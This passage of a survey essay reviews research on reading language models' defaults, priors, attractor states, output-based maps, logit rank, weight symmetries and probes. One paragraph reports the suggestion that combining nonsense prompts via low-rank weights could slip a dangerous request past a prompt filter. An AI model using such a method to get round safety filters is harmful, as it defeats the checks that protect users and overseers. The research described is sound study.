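The measure is 0 if all tokens are equally likely and 1 if a single token has all the probability. A model that divided its probability evenly among 100 tokens out of 50,000 would score 0.57. The models' distributions stayed concentrated even when the input was meaningless, and the paper concludes that language models can't produce uniform ones. Good training should lead to concentrated distributions. Real documents rarely begin with a random token, so a uniform distribution would be a bad prediction, and it isn't especially neutral.

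### The definition of an empty string

A prompt can also leave its subject blank. *What's up with all the non-Mormons?*, a post on an internet forum, describes asking the base version of GPT-4 to complete a sentence giving a typical definition of "", an empty pair of quotation marks. At temperature 0 the model wrote "A person who is not a member of the clergy". It gave the same answer to about ten other wordings of the prompt.

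The smaller base models GPT-2-xl and a version of OpenLLaMa also defined the empty string as a person outside the clergy, and two Pythia models defined it as a person who is not a Mormon. The post's author had expected definitions of silence or absence, and offers no firm explanation for what the models wrote instead. He compares GPT-4 to someone guessing the definition of a word they can't see.

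That comparison suggests that GPT-4 was completing a dictionary entry, which the prompt sets up even with nothing between the quotation marks. Dictionaries define "layman" in almost exactly these words, and temperature 0 favours stock phrases. At higher temperatures, GPT-4 also defined the empty string as a small round piece of metal and as a small circular object with a hole through it.

Small changes in the wording could change the answer completely. When the prompt began "According to my dictionary", the temperature-0 answer became "to make a hole in something". Another prompt included the start of an answer, about a person who is not a member of "the Church", and the model had to name the church. At temperature 0.5, more than 30% of the answers named the Mormon church and almost all the rest named the Church of England. When the empty string was in single quotation marks instead of double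 ones, no answers named the Mormon church.

Image generators have something similar. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) studies default images, the stock pictures that a generator produces for unrelated prompts it can't interpret, such as altered words or words in Finnish and Tagalog. Deliberately confusing prompts, such as email addresses, produced these images too rarely to be useful, so even this fallback depends on the kind of meaningless input the model receives.

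### A quarter of a million texts with no topic

If no single prompt is neutral, using many prompts may cancel out their peculiarities. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, tried this with 36 short openings that name no topic, including "Actually," "Let's break this down." and some that were only punctuation. They used these openings to collect 16,000 texts from each of 16 post-trained models from four families, or 256,000 in total. One of these models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, also labelled every text by subject, including its own.

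They left out the chat template, the hidden formatting that marks which words come from the user and which from the assistant. With the template, the models often asked what the user wanted to discuss. The template also affected responses to clear requests. When asked for a metaphor about time, 14 models using the template mostly wrote that time is a river or a weaver. Without it, they also compared time to a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow.

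The families had clearly different habits:

| Model family | Mathematics and programming, share of texts | Religion, share of texts | Programming texts at an advanced or expert level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS (OpenAI) | 51.7% | under 0.05% | 68.2% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 22.7% | 2.6% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek | 19.9% | 4.6% | 56.4% |
| Llama (Meta) | under 19.9% | 1.9% | 27.6% |

Llama wrote more literature, psychology and philosophy, and Qwen often wrote multiple-choice exam questions. From a single text, a simple classifier identified the model family 80.4% of the time and the exact model 49.6% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing the exact model among 16. The samples therefore distinguish a model from other models quite well.

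The results seem reliable for prompts of these kinds. Kwon and Zou repeatedly split the openings into halves balanced by style, and the two halves gave similar mixtures of subjects. Labels from two other models matched the first model's on about three-quarters of the texts and showed the same broad differences between families.

But the style of the opening still affected what the model wrote about. Openings such as "This article presents" led to more medicine and biology, while conversational openings and bare punctuation led to more mathematics and programming, so a different mix of styles would have given different percentages. The 36 openings are a choice of $p(c)$, and nobody knows what the right mix would be.

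Leaving out the template also puts a post-trained model in a situation that its later training hardly covered, and 6.8% of the texts broke down into endless repetition, ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen. Some of Llama's repeated passages were links to social media accounts, and one text included links to real personal accounts. A developer would want to know about these failures, but most users never encounter the models in this condition.

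The subjects a model chose also didn't show what it was good at. Less than 0.2% of GPT-OSS's texts were about law, the lowest share of any model family, but Kwon and Zou note that it isn't necessarily worse than the others on legal tests. A model can have legal knowledge that it doesn't use until a prompt includes a legal question.

### Agents with no task

A researcher can tell the model that it has no instructions instead of just leaving them out. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) told six models that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Each model could save notes and send messages to a human operator. He ran each model three times. Each run had ten cycles, and the model's final response in one cycle became part of its input in the next.

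In seven of the 18 runs, the model gave itself a project. In one, OpenAI's o3 started with the behaviour of ants, invented a search algorithm based on "negative pheromones", wrote code for it and looked for bugs. In four runs, the model experimented on itself. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, wrongly predicted what it would do first in the next cycle. In the other seven, the model wrote philosophically about its own nature. GPT-5 and o3 worked on projects in every run and Claude Opus 4.1 wrote philosophy in every run, while Grok 4 did something different each time.

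Szeider thinks these patterns probably reflect the models' training data and design, not self-awareness. They also depend on his instructions, which were far from neutral. The system prompt described the model as an autonomous agent "designed for continuous exploration", told it that it existed in cycles and ended with "Enjoy!" A fitting continuation of this text could easily be about the model's own existence. The temperatures were between 0 and 0.2, so three similar runs are weaker evidence of a stable tendency than they would be at temperature 1. Comparing several differently worded versions of "you have no task" would show how much of the behaviour came from the wording.

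### Chains that converge to a prior

Feeding a model's output back to it might remove the influence of the first prompt. Cognitive scientists have a version of this method, called iterated learning, that comes with a mathematical guarantee. One person sees some data and guesses what produced it. The experimenter generates new data from that guess and shows it to the next person, and so on.

A Bayesian reasoner starts with a prior $p(h)$, which gives the probability of each hypothesis $h$ before any data arrive. After seeing data $d$, the reasoner updates it to a posterior:

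$$p(h \mid d) = \frac{p(d \mid h)\,p(h)}{p(d)}$$

Suppose everyone in the chain has the same prior, and each person's guess is a random draw from the posterior. In 2007, Griffiths and Kalish showed that the guesses then converge to the prior, whatever data the chain began with. To see why, suppose that the current guess $h$ already has the distribution $p(h)$. The probability that the next guess is $h'$ is:

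$$\sum_h p(h) \sum_d p(d \mid h)\,p(h' \mid d) = \sum_d p(d)\,p(h' \mid d) = p(h')$$

So the chain leaves the prior unchanged. If the chain can get from any hypothesis to any other, and doesn't cycle between them in a fixed order, it converges to the prior from any starting point.

A small example has two hypotheses, A with a prior of 0.7 and B with a prior of 0.3. The data are a single digit, 0 or 1, and the probability of a 1 is 0.8 under A and 0.4 under B. The overall probability of a 1 is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68. The posterior probability of A is 0.56/0.68, or about 0.824, after a 1, and 0.14/0.32, or about 0.438, after a 0.

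If the current guess is A, the next data will be a 1 with probability 0.8 and a 0 with probability 0.2. The chance that the next guess is also A is 0.8 × 0.824 + 0.2 × 0.438, or about 0.746. If the current guess is B, the chance that the next one is A is 0.4 × 0.824 + 0.6 × 0.438, or about 0.592. The influence of the start disappears quickly:

| Step | Probability of A, starting from A | Probability of A, starting from B |
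|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.746 | 0.592 |
| 2 | 0.707 | 0.683 |
| 3 | 0.701 | 0.697 |

Both columns approach 0.7, the prior probability of A. The individual chain never stops switching between A and B, and in the long run it spends 70% of its time on A.

### Zhu and Griffiths's experiments

If language models answer like these Bayesian reasoners, a chain of ordinary replies could show a model's assumptions before it gets any data. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tried this with GPT-4 at temperature 1 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, running 100 chains of 12 steps for each task.

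In one task, the program prompted GPT-4 for the age a random 20-year-old man might reach. If GPT-4 answered 65, the program drew a new age at random between 1 and 65, say 51, and repeated the question for a man of that age. Other chains covered film takings, film lengths, poem lengths, baking times for cakes and the reigns of pharaohs. In each case the most common values were close to those from earlier experiments with people, though GPT-4's values were more realistic for pharaohs' reigns, which people overestimate, perhaps because they have modern lifespans in mind.

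In another task, GPT-4 saw how often a gene was active with and without a certain protein, and estimated how strongly the protein affected it. The prior from the chains again looked like the human one, though Zhu and Griffiths could compare the two only by eye, because the human data were available only as graphs. They also checked whether this prior predicted GPT-4's answers to new, similar questions. It did little or no better than assuming that all strengths were equally likely. Its typical error was 0.19, against 0.21 for that assumption, where the protein activated the gene, and 0.27 against 0.26 where the protein suppressed it.

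Zhu and Griffiths then used the method on questions that GPT-4 tended to avoid answering directly. The median dates were 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars. There are no human results to compare these figures with, so they depend entirely on the assumption that GPT-4 answers by sampling from a posterior. Zhu and Griffiths call this the method's key assumption and say it needs more study.

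### A prior that may not exist

In the coin task, GPT-4 was given the results of ten tosses and predicted how many of the next 100 would be heads. The program used that prediction to generate ten new tosses for the next round. Over successive rounds, the predictions moved towards the extremes, as if they were based on a prior that most coins land almost always heads or almost always tails. Experiments with people had produced the same pattern.

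Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer a simpler explanation. Suppose a model has no prior and just repeats the proportion it saw, so that 3 heads in 10 tosses leads to a prediction of 30 in 100. The next ten tosses will have 3 heads on average, but might have 2 or 5, so the number of heads will drift as the chain continues. Every such chain eventually reaches 0 or 10 heads and stays there, because the model then predicts 0 or 100. The average number of heads across many chains doesn't change, so a chain that starts at 3 heads has a 30% chance of ending at 10.

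This can be tested by changing where the chain starts. The final distribution depends on the start if the model repeats proportions, but not if it samples from posteriors. Cui and Yu varied the starting number of heads for six models. GPT-4o mini's results depended on the start and closely matched the predictions for a model that repeats proportions. The results for two Claude models centred on an even split from every start, as expected if their prior is that most coins are fair. Llama-3.1-70B's results also didn't depend on the start, but favoured low numbers of heads.

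Passing the test isn't enough, however. GPT-4o's chains ended at all heads from every start, but its default is unlikely to be that every coin always lands heads. Cui and Yu found that it avoided predicting zero heads, so its chains could get stuck only at all heads.

They didn't test GPT-4 Turbo, the version Zhu and Griffiths used, so the original coin result could still reflect a prior. The original experiment used coins with starting probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and comparing where those three groups of chains ended would help settle whether it does.

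In the lifespan task, all six models gave similar results from every starting point. This makes the chains more trustworthy, but they could still converge to something other than the prior. The question asks for a prediction, and a model may answer with its best guess instead of a random draw. In the example with A and B, a model that always chose the likelier hypothesis would choose A about 67% of the time in the long run, instead of 70%. If the prior for A were 0.9, it would choose A after either digit, so the chain would stay at A.

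The model may also make different assumptions from the program about how the data arise. The program draws the man's age uniformly from his whole lifespan, and the guarantee requires the model to assume the same. But a model could reasonably treat "a random 20-year-old man" as any man who has survived to 20. Suppose such a model assumes that half of men die at 40 and half at 80. Given an age of 20, it assigns each lifespan a probability of one half, and given an age of 60, it always answers 80. The chain will then produce 80 two-thirds of the time, so an observer would overestimate how long the model assumes men live.

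Even a perfect chain would recover a prior only for the setting described in its prompt. At every step, the coin prompt includes an instruction to imagine taking part in a psychology experiment about a biased coin. A prompt set in a casino might produce a different prior.

### Loops of pictures and conversations

People have built looser chains from pictures and descriptions. A user asks a model to describe a photograph, gives the description to an image generator, asks the model to describe the new picture, and repeats the process. When ChatGPT processed a photograph of a couple having dinner this way, the couple became younger and better looking, and every drink gained a slice of lime. After a few more rounds, several little pots of sauce appeared on the table. The details had moved towards what is usual in pictures of such dinners, which comes close to the popular idea of a platonic form.

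*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) measured how soon such loops settle. From the second round onwards, successive pictures generally had a CLIP-based similarity above 0.75, where identical pictures score 1. The pictures could still have drifted slowly, because each could resemble the one before it even if the tenth looked nothing like the first.

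If the describer and the generator were consistent with a single joint distribution over images and descriptions, the loop would work like iterated learning. In the long run it would move through everything the generator draws, from dinners to cities to dogs, and each subject would appear as often as it does in that distribution. A loop that keeps producing dinners still depends on its starting photograph. It has replaced that photograph's unusual details with common ones, so it shows what a typical dinner looks like for these models, but little about how often they would depict one.

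A language model can also talk to a copy of itself with no human involved. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) studied such conversations by turning the messages into coordinates that place similar texts near each other. The conversations began in the same region, but each model's then moved towards a region of its own. When the researchers repeated some of the conversations with different random seeds, the new versions ended in similar places.

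One of these end states is the "spiritual bliss" state that earlier researchers had described, in which conversations between models become spiritual or meditative and may shrink to a few symbols. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached this state in the first half of their conversations and stayed there. Other conversations never reached it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also judged which phase each conversation had reached, so a second judge would be a useful check.

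The iterated-learning result does not support the view that such an end state is the model's true character, revealed once the humans have gone, because nothing in these conversations corresponds to data drawn from a hypothesis. Each step in iterated learning also uses only the latest data, whereas each reply in a conversation usually depends on all the earlier messages, so an accidental turn towards poetry in the third message can still affect the thirtieth.

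Small tendencies can also build up. If each reply is 5% more enthusiastic than the message before it, the twentieth will be about 2.7 times as enthusiastic as the opening, although no single reply is unusual for that model. Some states are easy to enter but hard to leave, like the coin chain at ten heads. In Kwon and Zou's collection, more than 96% of the texts that began to repeat themselves kept repeating until they reached the length limit.

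Researchers could separate these causes by changing one part of the loop at a time. They could start with an angry message or a page of accounts, pass on only the latest message instead of the whole conversation, or replace one of the two models. If the conversations still ended in meditation, the tendency would come from the model's individual replies and should also appear in a large sample of its answers to ordinary first messages.

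## Can a model be described mathematically from its outputs?

An observer can turn a model's answers to chosen prompts into numbers instead of reading them. Some methods use these numbers to place the model on a map among other models. Others look for patterns in the model's probabilities that would allow a shorter description, or train a second network to imitate the model.

### Placing models on a map

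The data kernel perspective space is a map that needs nothing from the models except their answers. Acharyya, Trosset and colleagues (2024), in *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space*, studied when such a map is reliable. Several models answer the same queries, each of them many times. An embedding model, a separate network that gives similar texts similar lists of numbers, converts every answer into a list. The program then averages the lists for each query, so model $i$ becomes a table $\bar{X}_i$ with one row per query. For $m$ queries, the distance between two models is:

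$$D_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} \left\| \bar{X}_i - \bar{X}_j \right\|$$

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of all the squared differences between the two tables. (The 2024 paper divides by $m$. Embeddings are bounded, so that would shrink every distance towards zero as the number of queries grew. Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues (2025), in *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models*, divide by $\sqrt{m}$.)

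The last step is multidimensional scaling, which resembles drawing a map from a table of distances between towns. It looks for a point $z_i$ for each model that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{i,j} \left( \| z_i - z_j \| - D_{ij} \right)^2$$

Rotating or reflecting the map doesn't change the distances, so the axes have no fixed meaning.

Suppose the embedding is a single number, 1 if a reply has a certain feature and 0 if not. Each average is then a rate. Three models might have these rates:

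| Query and feature | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back pain: recommends a doctor | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Job offer: recommends accepting | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Lying to a friend: calls it wrong | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

With only the first two queries, the distances are $0.8/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.57$ from A to B, $0.6/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.42$ from A to C, and about 0.71 from B to C, so A's nearest neighbour is C. A map could put A at (0, 0), B at (0.57, 0) and C at (0, 0.42).

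Adding the third query changes the distances to 0.46 from A to B, 0.58 from A to C and 0.74 from B to C. B is now at (0.46, 0) and C at (0, 0.58), so A's nearest neighbour is B, although none of the models has changed.

Averaging the embeddings can also hide variety in a model's answers. A model that always gives moderate advice could have the same average embedding as one that alternates between two extremes. *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* (Helm, Ohata and Priebe, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing the whole distributions of embedded answers.

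### When the map settles down

Acharyya and colleagues prove that, for a fixed set of models and queries, the map's distances approach those of an ideal map as the number of repeated answers grows. The ideal map is the one drawn from the exact averages.

If the number of queries grows too, the proof needs two more conditions. The ideal distances have to approach a limit, which they might not do if the observer switched between ever longer runs of medical and legal queries. The answers also mustn't vary too much for the number of repeats. If $\gamma_{ij}$ is the total variance of model $i$'s embedded answers to query $j$, and $r$ is the number of repeats, the requirement is that for every model:

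$$\frac{1}{r} \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \gamma_{ij} \to 0$$

Language models have a maximum output length, so the variance is bounded and this condition holds whenever $r$ keeps growing. The 2025 paper adds an error bound for finite samples. The bound's main term is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of repeats, so halving that term takes four times as many repeats.

Acharyya and colleagues (2024) tested up to 50 "models", each of which was Llama-3-8B-Chat with a different sentence about the statistician R. A. Fisher placed before the query. For example, one sentence praised his work on experimental design and another criticised his views on eugenics. They asked up to 174 questions about Fisher, 50 times each. The map became more accurate with more repeats and more questions, and extra questions seemed to help more than extra repeats.

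The map made from all the data stood in for the true map, which was not available. A map made from a larger part of the same data would be expected to come closer to it, so this is a fairly weak test. The method also maps a model together with its prompt, since adding one sentence to the prompt was enough to create a new "model".

### Choosing useful queries

Helm, Ohata and Priebe tested how much the choice of queries matters when telling models apart by their answers. They trained 100 versions of a small Qwen model on questions and answers from Yahoo, half of them on data that included politics, and then tried to identify that half from the models' answers alone. Five queries about politics separated the two groups well. Queries about topics absent from all the training data separated them much less, though still better than chance on average.

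To explain this, they write the squared distance between models $f$ and $f'$ on a query $q$ as a sum over $k$ kinds of difference:

$$d^2(q; f, f') = \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \alpha_\ell(q)\, \phi_\ell(f, f')$$

Here $\phi_\ell$ is how much the models differ in one respect, and $\alpha_\ell$ is how strongly the query brings that difference out. If only one kind of difference matters and 80% of queries don't bring it out at all, the chance that none of ten random queries brings it out is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. With 30 queries it is about 0.1%. So a modest number of queries can be enough to classify models, given enough labelled examples. An observer with no particular difference in mind can't choose queries this way.

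Such maps can also be used to predict a new model's benchmark score. Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, do this by comparing the model's answers with stored answers from older models. They report the same average error as simpler methods with far fewer queries.

### Scoring the same texts with every model

Models can also be mapped without sampling from them. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) describes a method that records the log-probability each model assigns to the same 10,000 texts. The texts were passages of up to 1,024 bytes from the Pile, a public collection of training text. The method requires the weights, or a service that returns the probability of any text supplied to it, but the resulting coordinates have no sampling noise. Processing a model with seven billion weights takes about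 ten minutes on one graphics card.

After subtracting each model's average over the texts and then each text's average over the models, model $i$ has a vector $q_i$ of $N$ = 10,000 numbers. Distances between these vectors have a meaning that embedding distances lack, because they approximate the KL divergence between the models' distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_i, p_j) \approx \frac{1}{2N} \| q_i - q_j \|^2$$

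The reason is easiest to see with $\delta(x) = \log p_i(x) - \log p_j(x)$, the difference between the two log-probabilities. The KL divergence is the average of $\delta$ over texts from $p_i$. The probabilities in $p_j$ add up to 1, so if $\delta$ is small:

$$1 = E_{p_i}\left[e^{-\delta}\right] \approx 1 - E_{p_i}[\delta] + \tfrac{1}{2} E_{p_i}[\delta^2]$$

The average of $\delta$ is therefore about half the average of $\delta^2$, which is close to half the variance of $\delta$. We can estimate this variance from the fixed texts if they resemble what both models would write.

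For two coins that land heads 60% and 50% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.0201 in natural-log units and half the variance is 0.0197. If the second coin lands heads 99% of the time, the figures are 1.18 and 2.11, so the approximation is much better for similar models than for very different ones. Among 287 related models, squared distances on the map had a correlation of 0.90 with another estimate of the KL divergence, which was used because the exact value was too difficult to calculate.

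The map covers 1,018 models and places related models near each other. For example, nine of the ten nearest neighbours of Meta's Llama-3-8B have "Llama 3" in their names. The models' coordinates also predicted their average scores on six benchmarks with a correlation of 0.976, though the paper warns that near-copies of a model may have been in both the training and test data, which would make prediction easier.

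Although the vectors are long, 82 dimensions account for 95% of the variation among the models. The map depends on which texts are used, however, and including more computer code would spread out the coding models.

A model's mathematical description also depends on the prompt. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) maps 552 models, where each coordinate is the log-probability a model gives to a fixed response to a fixed prompt. Adding "Let's think step by step." to the prompts moved the models in broadly similar directions. Repeating each prompt moved them in another direction, and doing both moved them by roughly the sum of the two shifts.

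### A matrix of histories and futures

A map of many models reveals little about any one of them considered alone. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, look for structure within a single model. They build a matrix with a row for each "history" $h$, meaning the start of a text. Each column stands for a "future" $f$, a piece of text placed after the history, together with a possible next token $z$. The entry is the token's log-probability after both, minus the average over the vocabulary $V$:

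$$L_{h,(f,z)} = \log p(z \mid h f) - \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{z' \in V} \log p(z' \mid h f)$$

If this matrix included every possible history and future, it would contain all the model's predictions but be far too large to write down. It might still have a short description if its rows were related. Suppose two histories have the rows (4, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 2). A third history with the row (2, 1, 2) adds nothing new, because its row is the average of the other two. The rank of a matrix is the number of rows needed to produce all the others by scaling and adding. A matrix of rank 2 with a million rows could be rebuilt from two rows and two numbers for each of the others.

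When the futures are empty, a standard model's matrix must have low rank. The model computes its next-token scores from a final list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, so the rank can't be much higher than the length of that list. This limit doesn't apply to longer futures, because the model does a new calculation after each one. The new finding is that the matrix is still close to low rank for longer futures.

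### How close to low rank?

Golowich and colleagues tested five trained models on text including encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and code. Their largest matrices had about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures, with only the 50 most likely tokens for each future. They calculated each matrix's singular values, which measure how much of the matrix each successive pattern accounts for. The $i$-th singular value was roughly proportional to $i^{-a}$, with $a$ about 0.536 for OLMo-7b, an openly released model.

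The error left by an approximation of rank $r$ depends on the sum of $i^{-2a}$ over the remaining patterns. If $a$ is above 0.5, this sum stays finite however large the matrix is, so a fixed rank can give a fixed relative accuracy. If $a$ is below 0.5, the rank has to grow in proportion to the matrix's size. An untrained version of OLMo-1b had an exponent $a$ of 0.374, so the structure comes from training and not just from the network's design. In this model, the structure appeared early in training.

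The exponent stayed about the same in smaller parts of the matrix, which supports extending the pattern to larger matrices. But 0.536 is only slightly above the threshold, and a matrix of all possible texts would be far larger than any tested. Accuracy also improves slowly with rank. A follow-up paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), reports that the average error for a small OLMo 2 model fell roughly as $d^{-0.1}$, where $d$ is the rank, so halving the error takes about a thousand times the rank. The rank is therefore low compared with the size of the matrix, but may still be far too high for a person to understand.

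### Answering one prompt with the help of others

If a prompt's row is a combination of other rows, the model's answers to other prompts should be enough to produce an answer to it. Golowich and colleagues tested this in their first paper. They fitted a weight $v_h$ for each of a set of other histories, so that the weighted sum of those rows matched the target prompt's row as closely as possible. To generate the token at position $t$, the program gave the model each of those histories followed by the tokens generated so far, and combined the resulting score vectors $L_{h,t}$:

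$$z_t \sim \mathrm{softmax}\left( \sum_h v_h L_{h,t} \right)$$

Softmax turns scores into probabilities, as in the temperature formula at $T = 1$. The program repeated this for 15 tokens, without giving the model the target prompt during generation.

The method worked even when the histories were nonsense made by shuffling tokens from Wikipedia passages. The continuations generally showed traces of the target prompt. Their next-token probabilities were also closer to the model's real ones than those from an earlier training checkpoint or from the same model with a shortened context.

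Golowich and colleagues suggest that someone might use this to get around a filter that blocks dangerous prompts, because the model would receive only nonsense. But to fit the weights, they first had to put the target prompt into the model, followed by many different futures. They think a weaker model might supply the weights instead, because different models' matrices have similar relationships between rows, but they did not try this.

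### Learning the whole distribution

Low rank also suggests a compact form for the model. Golowich and colleagues prove that a model over texts of fixed length has exact rank $d$ or less if and only if it is equivalent to a simple machine. The machine keeps a state $x_t$ of $d$ numbers, draws each token from probabilities calculated from that state, and then multiplies the state by a matrix that depends on the token and its position:

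$$z_t \sim \mathrm{softmax}(B_t x_{t-1}), \qquad x_t = A_{z_t,t}\, x_{t-1}$$

The state summarises everything in the text so far that affects what comes next. In that respect it is like the short code that an ordinary language model lacks.

Recovering this machine from samples alone can be practically impossible, even at rank 2. Suppose each text is a string of random bits followed by one final bit. The final bit indicates, with occasional errors, whether a secret subset of the earlier bits contains an odd number of ones. Cryptographers believe no fast program can find the secret subset from such samples, however many it uses.

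The problem becomes easy if the observer can choose the strings and see the probabilities. Flipping a bit swaps the final bit's two probabilities if the flipped bit is in the secret subset, and has no effect otherwise, so the observer can find the whole subset with one query per bit plus one for comparison. Golowich and colleagues generalise this to an algorithm that can learn any exactly low-rank model. The number of queries and the running time grow only polynomially with the rank, the vocabulary size, the text length and the required accuracy. On average, the learned model is within a chosen total variation distance of the original.

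The follow-up extends the guarantee to models that are only approximately low rank, as real ones are. But the guarantee requires the error to fall much faster with rank $d$ than the observed $d^{-0.1}$, so it doesn't yet apply to the measured models. In a demonstration, a simplified version of the algorithm learned from a tiny model trained on children's stories. At rank 4,000 it wrote readable but clumsy sentences, such as "One day was a little girl".

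An observer with such a machine would have an explicit formula for the distribution and could analyse it with well-understood mathematics, but would still have to work out what each of the 4,000 numbers in the state means. Golowich and colleagues leave open whether anyone can extract recognisable concepts from these numbers.

### Training a copy

Most developers who want to copy a model use distillation, which means training a student network, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a teacher network. If the teacher's probabilities are available, the student can learn to match them at each token. Otherwise, it can learn from sampled replies.

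A good student model behaves much like its teacher on the kinds of prompt used for training, although it may miss rare behaviours. The student is also a neural network, so it may be just as hard to describe mathematically as the teacher. Its owner can inspect its internals, but what they find may not be true of the teacher.

### Many sets of weights for one distribution

Even a perfect copy of a model's behaviour wouldn't reveal its weights. A network's hidden units are the small calculations between its input and output. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, leaves the output unchanged, as *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) explains. A layer of 1,000 units can be rearranged in about $4 \times 10^{2567}$ ways without changing the model's behaviour.

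Two networks with the same outputs can also have weights that differ by more than their order. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A unit that computes $\max(0, 2x)$ and passes on three times the result has the same effect as one that computes $\max(0, 6x)$ and passes on the result unchanged. *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability* (2020) notes that reversing the signs of all the incoming and outgoing weights of a tanh unit, another common type, has no effect on the output.

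Transformers have similar freedom in attention, the part of the network that determines how much each token draws on the others. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) explains that attention scores depend on the product of a query matrix and a key matrix. In the basic design, doubling every weight in one and halving every weight in the other leaves the scores unchanged.

These changes only relabel or rescale the same calculation. The 2020 paper proves that two simple tanh networks that compute the same function can differ only in these ways. For larger models, according to *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), identical behaviour implies that the final layers are related by an invertible affine map (a linear transformation plus a shift), under standard technical assumptions. We can infer much less about earlier layers, and an observer who has only samples never knows the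 behaviour exactly.

Networks with spare capacity can also produce the same outputs while computing different things internally. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) points out that if two hidden units are identical, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the output. Suppose both units detect whether a text is in French, and their outgoing weights to every later unit are 5 and −5. Their effects cancel, so no number of samples or probability queries could distinguish the network from one without them. But anyone who inspected the units could tell whether the text was in French.

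An observer could choose between them by assuming that the model is the network with the smallest weights. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, this assumption leaves only one possible arrangement of internal activity. It would remove the two French detectors, because they add to the size of the weights without affecting the output. The assumption would give the right answer about a real model only if training had removed the detectors too.

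## Does looking inside the model show what it knows?

The two French detectors that cancel each other out don't affect the model's outputs, but someone with the weights could find them by running a French text through the network and looking at its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. At each token position, a transformer keeps one long list of these numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and updates. A given text produces the same activations every time, apart from small rounding differences, so the observer doesn't need to sample.

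The observer still has to choose the text that the model processes. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment, from dispositional ones, which are usually inactive, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, the activations would encode the occurrent attitudes and the weights would encode the dispositional ones. On this view, nearly everything a model knows is inactive while it processes any particular sentence. The methods below all read activations, so they can detect a piece of knowledge only if some input activates it.

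### Thought logs and microscopes

Chalmers calls his goal propositional interpretability. A proposition is a claim that can be true or false, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge is large". A propositional attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it or giving it a 25% chance. His central challenge is "thought logging", building systems that record an AI system's most relevant attitudes over time.

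A record of active concepts would not be enough, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a system that represents "Don't kill humans". A record of propositions would not be enough either, because a system that represents an earthquake might believe that it has happened or have it as a goal. To avoid arguments about whether AI systems have minds, Chalmers also counts much simpler states, such as those of a thermostat that represents a temperature of 60 degrees and aims for 70.

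Researchers pursuing "microscope AI" study a trained model to learn about the world. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) list this as a goal of their field in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that if a network beats every human-designed tool for a scientific problem, it probably represents something that nobody yet knows, and researchers could try to find out what. They also describe a small transformer that learned to do modular addition (clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 is 2) with a method based on Fourier transforms, which break signals into waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect.

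A thought log should include a model's mistakes, since they help explain its behaviour. Someone using a model as a microscope to learn about the world wants only what is true, and has to check any discovery against outside evidence.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. To build one for truth, a researcher could run 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements through a model and record the activation $h$ at the last token of each. Training then finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that best separate the two groups:

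$$P(\text{true} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The researcher tests the probe on new statements. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain enough information to tell true statements from false ones. Gekhman and colleagues found their evidence for hidden knowledge with a probe of this kind.

The standard objection to probing is that the probe itself may have learned to work out the answer. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof implies that even an untrained network's activations preserve the whole text, so a powerful enough probe could recover the text and work out the answer from it, even if the network had learned nothing.

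Using a simple probe helps, because the formula above can only weigh the numbers and add them up. But with several thousand weights, even a simple probe can memorise a lot. To measure how much, researchers can assign each word a random label, A or B, which the model has no reason to have learned. They train the same kind of probe to predict these labels and test it on new sentences containing the same words. If a probe scores 95% at telling nouns from verbs and 93% on the random labels, the first result means little. If it scores 55% on the random labels, the activations probably do make the difference between nouns and verbs easy to read. Researchers can also train the probe on an untrained copy of the network as a control.

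Neither control rules out a badly chosen set of examples. If the true statements are mostly about famous places, the probe may detect fame rather than truth. Sharkey and colleagues list this problem and note that probes detect correlations, so a probe may find information the model never uses.

### Changing an activation to see what happens

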